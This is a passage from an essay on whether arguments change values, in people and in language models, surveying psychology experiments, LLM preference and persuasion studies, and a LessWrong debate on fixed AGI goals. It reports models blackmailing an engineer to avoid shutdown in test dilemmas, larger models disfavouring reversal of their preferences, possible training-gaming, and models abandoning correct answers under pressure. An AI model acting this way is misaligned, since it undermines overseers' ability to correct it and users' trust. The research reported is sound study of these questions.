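McLellan studied which parts of this procedure matter. Participants ranked the values. Three weeks later, McLellan randomly assigned them to one of four versions of the treatment or to a control group, and they ranked the values again four weeks after that. The treatments drew on three kinds of information: the participant's own rankings, their peers' rankings, and the experimenter's interpretation, which pointed out any conflict between the participant's values and self-image. Earlier experiments with the basic procedure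 had raised equality and freedom in people's rankings. Rokeach reported in 1971 that such changes lasted more than a year. He also found that students who had received the message were more likely than those in the control group to respond when the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, invited them to join.

Pointing out an inconsistency can have lasting effects, but there are several possible explanations. A student who moves equality from eleventh place to eighth may have come to care more about it for its own sake. She may instead have realised that other people's freedom, which she already valued, depends on it. Or she may dislike being compared with opponents of civil rights. Rokeach's theory was that people change their values because they become dissatisfied with themselves, and shame can cause that dissatisfaction as easily as a good reason can. Moving equality up three places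 also pushes three other values down, so the ranking can't show whether she cares more about equality or less about the others.

The procedure does not always work. *Genetically Modified Foods, Personal Values, Perceptions of Morality* describes a later experiment in which one group changed how much they valued power and where they stood on one broader dimension of values, but participants' overall orientation stayed the same.

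Bardi and Goodwin define value change as a change in how someone rates or ranks a value on a questionnaire, on the grounds that people know what their values are. *Values psychological perspectives* (2015) cautions that people may be unable to judge explicitly what they value, or may give the answer that makes them look good. If people can be wrong about their values, a new ranking may correct an earlier mistake without any change in the values themselves.

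Outside experiments, values seem to change slowly. *Stability and Change in American Value Priorities, 1968-1981* discusses four national surveys that used Rokeach's terminal values. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart found the rankings remarkably stable, though equality fell more than any other value. National averages can also stay the same while individuals change in opposite directions. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) cites work by Bardi and colleagues as evidence that human values are stable in longitudinal studies, which avoid this problem by following the same people over time. Most of these people may not have heard any new arguments, so the stability of their values doesn't show that they resist good ones.

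### What students bought after a class on eating meat

Questionnaires can't show whether people act on what they say. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) looked at what students bought for lunch. The study involved 1,332 students in four philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. Some read an essay by the philosopher James Rachels arguing that eating meat is unethical, and discussed it for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant. The others did the same with an essay about giving to charity. Both groups could also watch a related video.

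About a week later, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating the meat of factory farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior* reports no sign of a rebound during the two months the data covered.

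Cokelet and Singer had predicted a substantial fall. Schwitzgebel had predicted no detectable effect, partly because philosophy professors are much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is bad, but report eating it about as often. His prediction was wrong, which makes the result more convincing than if all three had expected it.

It is less clear that the argument was responsible. The teaching assistants chose which topic to teach, and everyone who taught the meat classes was a vegetarian who knew what the study was testing. Students may have wanted their teachers' approval, or they may have been upset by the optional video, which included footage of factory farms. Schwitzgebel and colleagues say they do not know which part of the teaching worked. In a follow-up study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer had 730 students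 read and discuss Rachels's essay, and half of them also watched a film with factory farm footage. Students again ate less meat.

Even if the argument alone led students to stop buying burgers, it may not have changed anyone's terminal values. Rachels starts from the principle that it is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason. Students who already cared about animals' pain could have stopped because they learned how farms treat cows, much as the loving sibling withheld the penicillin after reading the allergy test. A better test would use students who already know how farms treat cows, perhaps because they grew up on such farms. If they would pay more to spare a cow a known amount of pain after hearing the argument than before, a new belief about farming could not explain the difference.

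### Do people have utility functions to preserve?

The argument for preserving one's goals assumes that one has a definite set of goals. In the LessWrong essay *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, Kaj Sotala doubts that this describes people well. Sotala accepts that a sufficiently complicated utility function could represent anyone's preferences, but argues that other models are more useful. Sotala quotes the philosopher Tim van Gelder, who complains that utility theories treat utilities as static, can't explain well how or why they change, and leave out the hesitation and distress of deliberation.

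One alternative is decision field theory, in which a person's attention moves from one possible consequence to another, and each adds to the case for an option. The person acts once the total for some option reaches a threshold, which is higher for important decisions. Suppose a woman is considering a job abroad. Each time she thinks about the salary, the case for going rises by 3, and each time she thinks about her friends, it falls by 3. She will go if the total reaches 6 and stay if it reaches −6. So she goes if her first two thoughts are about the salary and stays if they are about her friends, although how much she values each is the same in both cases.

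This gives an argument another way to work. A friend who spends the evening talking about the salary might get her to go without telling her anything new or changing how much she cares about anything. An onlooker could easily mistake this for a change of values. Sotala points out that even this theory treats the payoffs as constant, and he thinks that in people they change too.

Commenters defended the simpler model. One thought that economists predict behaviour quite well by assuming that people roughly maximise some utility function, and doubted that results from artificial laboratory tests justified a more complicated theory. Another asked why nobody on LessWrong had got rich by offering people Dutch books, and suggested that most people refuse clever-looking bets. Sotala agreed that utility functions can be a useful simplification. This simplification is enough to predict how shoppers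 respond to prices, but it doesn't show that they have anything inside them they would want to protect from change.

People may also misidentify their terminal values. In *The Rhetorical Use of Values to Justify Social and Intergroup Attitudes*, students ranked Rokeach's terminal values by their relevance to abortion and nuclear weapons. Students for and against abortion both considered equality, self-respect and inner harmony relevant. If the same values can support either side, some people may be choosing a position first and finding values to justify it afterwards.

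People in an argument have a motive to call their values terminal, because doing so suggests that those values need no further defence. Someone may insist that freedom is sacred to them, then join a different political movement and find that they no longer feel this way. They may have lost a terminal value, or what felt like one may always have been a rule of thumb or a way of showing which side they were on.

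If a person's wants are partly unsettled, like those of the man who stopped believing in his grandmother's spirit, an argument may settle them without revealing or replacing a definite utility function. This makes it easier to explain why people change their minds about what they want, but harder to find a clear counterexample to the persuasion claim.

### Do language models have coherent preferences?

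Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from huge amounts of text and then from further training by their developers. Nobody writes a utility function into them, but Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested in *Utility Engineering* whether the models' preferences fit one anyway.

The researchers described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. Models sometimes answer the same question differently, so the researchers gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which measures how much its utility varies from one answer to the next. The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

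P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better this formula fits a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

The fit improved as models got larger. The largest ones preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three options. Their utilities for gambles were also closer to the expected utilities of the prizes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models gave their highest-utility answer more than 60% of the time.

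Mazeika and colleagues also tested how models rank outcomes in which their own preferences are reversed. If a model gives one outcome a utility of 5 and another a utility of 1, coming to prefer the second counts as a reversal of severity 4, the difference between the two utilities. Larger models tended to rank severe reversals lower than smaller models did. The preservation claim would lead us to expect this, though Mazeika and colleagues say it does not show that present models actively resist changes to their values. A model trained on many stories about people refusing to give up their principles might answer in the same way.

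Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences motivate models. They repeated the procedure with seven newer models and also found coherent choices. Their fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund something the model had ranked high or low. Other models judged the entries without knowing which reward was on offer.

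| What the prompts compared | How often judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked reward against low-ranked reward | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do well against not urging it | 76.8% |
| Telling it that it is "world-class" against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful reward against no reward | 40.5% |

Offering models the rewards they said they preferred made no detectable difference to how well they wrote. The models had room for improvement, since they wrote better when urged to, and they wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful. This counts against the explanation that they were like conscientious writers who do equally good work whichever charity gets the prize. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's coherent choices are not evidence that its preferences affect its behaviour elsewhere. The result applies mainly to effort, because a preference that doesn't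 affect how well a model writes could still affect which painting it would save.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found that models give inconsistent numbers when they estimate a person's preferences. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, it should also estimate that they would pay $10 to exchange the clock for the lamp. The models' answers departed from this pattern too much for any single utility function to summarise them. The models were judging what somebody else wanted, so the result doesn't contradict Mazeika and colleagues. But it shows that a model's answers can look like measurements of utility without a consistent utility function behind them.

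### How models respond to arguments

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) studied how far arguments move eight models on 78 moral dilemmas. They asked each model to rate its position from 1 (strongly favouring one option) to 7 (strongly favouring the other). They then reminded the model of its answer and gave it an argument for a different one.

Arguments moved models 30% to 50% of the way towards positions up to two points from their own, but only 7% to 24% of the way towards positions at least four points away. The distance moved may still be about the same, since these figures imply a shift of 0.6 to 1 point towards a position two points away and roughly 0.3 to 1 point towards one four points away.

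Wang and Koch checked whether the arguments for distant positions were worse, but the effect of distance changed little when they controlled for how persuasive and clear another model judged the arguments to be. The models may still have been responding to reasons, because it is often sensible to demand a stronger argument for a more surprising conclusion. Their other experiments are harder to explain this way. Models gave more weight to a view when told that it was their own earlier answer, even though this does not make the reasons for it any better. The more capable models could resist a majority of other models but gave in when all the others disagreed with them.

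In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had one model try to change another's mind over ten rounds of conversation about moral dilemmas and about whether to answer potentially unsafe requests. They tried several techniques, including giving information, appealing to the listener's values, and citing prominent people who held the view being argued for. The table gives the percentage of stated positions that changed.

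| Technique | GPT-5 | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 72.7 | 27.2 |
| Empathy | 65.7 | 29.3 |
| Prominent supporters | 64.4 | 15.1 |
| Social norms | 62.9 | 22.4 |
| Values | 60.8 | 22.8 |

GPT-5 changed its position almost as often when it was told about prominent supporters as when it was given information. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its position much less often, and information was nearly twice as effective as prominent supporters. Claude's pattern is closer to what we would expect if a model were assessing reasons, although a model might reasonably treat a well-informed person's opinion as evidence. Both models are more than a year old, and newer ones may respond differently.

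Geng and colleagues also tested behaviour, by giving models a task in which each action implied a position. With persuasion by information, GPT-5's actions changed in 43.3% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet's in 37.8%. Stated positions mostly changed early in the conversation, while actions changed more as it went on. The effect therefore extended to the models' actions, but it is unclear whether the models had adopted new terminal values, new beliefs or a new guess about what their partner wanted.

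Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, told nine older models that experts or most people favoured an answer, without giving any reasons for it. On factual questions, models corrected 40.2% of their wrong answers when told the right one, and abandoned 31.8% of their right answers when told a wrong one. On moral questions, the figures were 36.8% and 37.1%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can partly distinguish good pressure from bad on factual questions but not on moral ones.

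The comparison may be unfair to the models. Before any pressure, they agreed with the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3% of the time, about what random guessing would score. If the models found the answers marked right no more convincing than those marked wrong, we should expect them to give up both at the same rate, even if they were very good at judging reasons by their own standards. Still, the experiment shows that models often change a moral answer without being given an argument, so a change of answer is weak evidence of persuasion.

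### Changes that need no argument

Models' values can also appear to shift during a conversation when nobody is trying to persuade them. *Model vs. User* (2026) finds that models often express a value strongly in their first reply and more mildly later, even when researchers have not told them which values to express. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) finds that long conversations between models move from debate towards agreement. If two models usually end up agreeing, researchers may attribute a change to persuasion that would have happened anyway. To measure an argument's effect, they need to compare the conversation containing it with an equally long one that contains no argument.

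The effects of instructions also fade during a conversation. In *VALUEFLOW* (2026), researchers told models at the start to express strong benevolence, or its opposite, and then asked them 100 questions. In both cases the models drifted towards neutrality. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which tracks models' internal activity, finds that they drift away from their usual character as assistants most often in conversations about philosophy and therapy, while conversations about coding generally keep them stable. A philosophical discussion might therefore change a model's answers by changing the character it plays.

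One study that found little drift, *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, had models play people with particular values in a series of conversations. By its stricter measure, values changed in 1.9% of the characters played by GPT-4o and 6.4% of those played by Gemma-4-E4B. But keeping a character's values the same is part of playing the role well, so these low figures are weak evidence of how firmly a model holds values of its own.

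*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), which is about models' influence on people, argues that meaningful persuasion should outlast the conversation. Otherwise it is hard to distinguish from going along with someone to avoid conflict. By this standard, a conversation alone doesn't persuade today's chatbots, because it leaves the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged. A new conversation starts from the same place unless the system has stored notes from the old one. But the standard may be too strict here, since a man who took up his neighbour's cause after hearing good reasons, then forgot the whole evening, would still have been persuaded for a few hours.

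### Training models on reasons

Training does change the weights, so its effects can last. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut them down. One approach was to train a model on good behaviour in similar situations. Another was to train it on examples of an AI giving careful advice to *people* facing ethical dilemmas.

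Both approaches produced the same improvement on the test, but the advice required only a twenty-eighth as much training text and seemed to carry over better to other situations. Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. They also trained models on a combination of documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about AIs behaving well, which cut misbehaviour by more than two-thirds.

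Training a model on reasons for a conclusion adjusts its weights so that it becomes more likely to produce similar text. The model does not first assess the reasons and then decide whether to accept the change, so this is not persuasion. The same process could make it produce bad arguments for bad conclusions. Still, the reasons may affect what the model learns. Researchers could test this by training one model on good reasons for a set of conclusions and another on equally long but poor reasons for the same conclusions. If the first model then behaved better in unfamiliar situations, the quality of the reasons would have mattered, although training would still have caused the change.

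Training on particular situations can have narrow effects. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test after training on similar situations, but in very different situations it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. A model might also reason about how training will shape its values, and change its behaviour during training accordingly.

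### Why should a capable AI have a fixed goal?

In a 2022 LessWrong post, *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, the blogger nostalgebraist questioned why much writing about AI risk assumes that a highly capable AI would have a single goal that never changes. On the view the post criticises, an AI has many general abilities, such as planning and predicting what people will do, and a "wrapper" around them that directs them all towards one goal, and nothing the AI learns inside the wrapper can change that goal.

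People are highly capable without a wrapper, meaning a structure that directs everything they do toward one fixed goal. They can plan a chess tournament or a trip to buy milk, but their goals change over time, and they often welcome the change. So a wrapper doesn't seem necessary for great ability, and nostalgebraist asks why training should produce one. The usual argument for goal preservation doesn't answer this, because it applies only to agents that already have a wrapper. The answer matters for safety, since an AI without a wrapper might be morally uncertain and "persuadable through dialogue", as people are.

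In the replies to *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, Rob Bensinger argued that an agent's goals may be unstable at first but will tend to become stable. He imagines Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice and werewolf Alice want very different things, and each would do better if she could stop the other from undoing her work. Both therefore prefer stability, though they disagree about whose goals should last. Human Alice might chain up the werewolf or find a cure, or the two might agree to merge into a single agent with compromise goals.

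This fits Nora and her garden, but it is less convincing when a change happens only once or when the agent welcomes it. The student who learns to love classical music does not try to prevent that change while the music still bores her. Bensinger's argument also requires the agent to care about what happens after its goals change, which people do for only some of their goals.

Another participant thought the dangers didn't depend on fixed goals, because a mind that kept changing what it pursued could still want money, power and other things that are useful for many goals. The participant added that theorists often discuss agents with fixed goals because they are easier to analyse and because they show that an agent could be extremely capable and still behave in a certain way. Those are good reasons to study such agents, but they don't make it more likely that engineers will build them.

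The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks learning systems have something like a spread of values, with different ones active in different situations, and that the spread changes as they meet new situations. Suppose someone with ordinary values, such as being kind and not stealing, has to choose between charities. These values give little guidance, so the person considers utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most welfare. It helps with the choice of charity, but it also implies that they should steal when stealing would do more good. They might then limit utilitarianism to choices about charity, revise it, or reject it. Pope thinks much of moral philosophy consists of this process, and that AI systems able to acquire values will probably do something similar.

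On this account, an agent's existing values can give it a reason to adopt a new one, because they don't determine what it should do in every situation. This can be true even if those values aren't irrational or mistaken. But they still affect which new values the agent can accept, so an argument for utilitarianism would have to offer something useful by the standards of the values the agent already has.

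A later reader of the discussion thought that any pull towards fixed goals would be tiny compared with the effect of the training data and methods. The experiments on language models fit this view better than they fit the wrapper, since models' answers change with the conversation and the effects of training can be limited to some situations. But Bensinger's prediction is about much more capable systems, and we can't learn from these experiments what those will be like. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models express more coherent preferences, and more dislike of having them reversed, which gives his view some support.

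Pope agreed with nostalgebraist that AI systems would probably be uncertain about morality, but thought an AI much smarter than its human listener was less likely to be open to persuasion through dialogue. Such an AI could easily be uncertain about morality and still be hard for a person to persuade. It might revise its values whenever it found a good argument, but have already considered every argument a person could offer.
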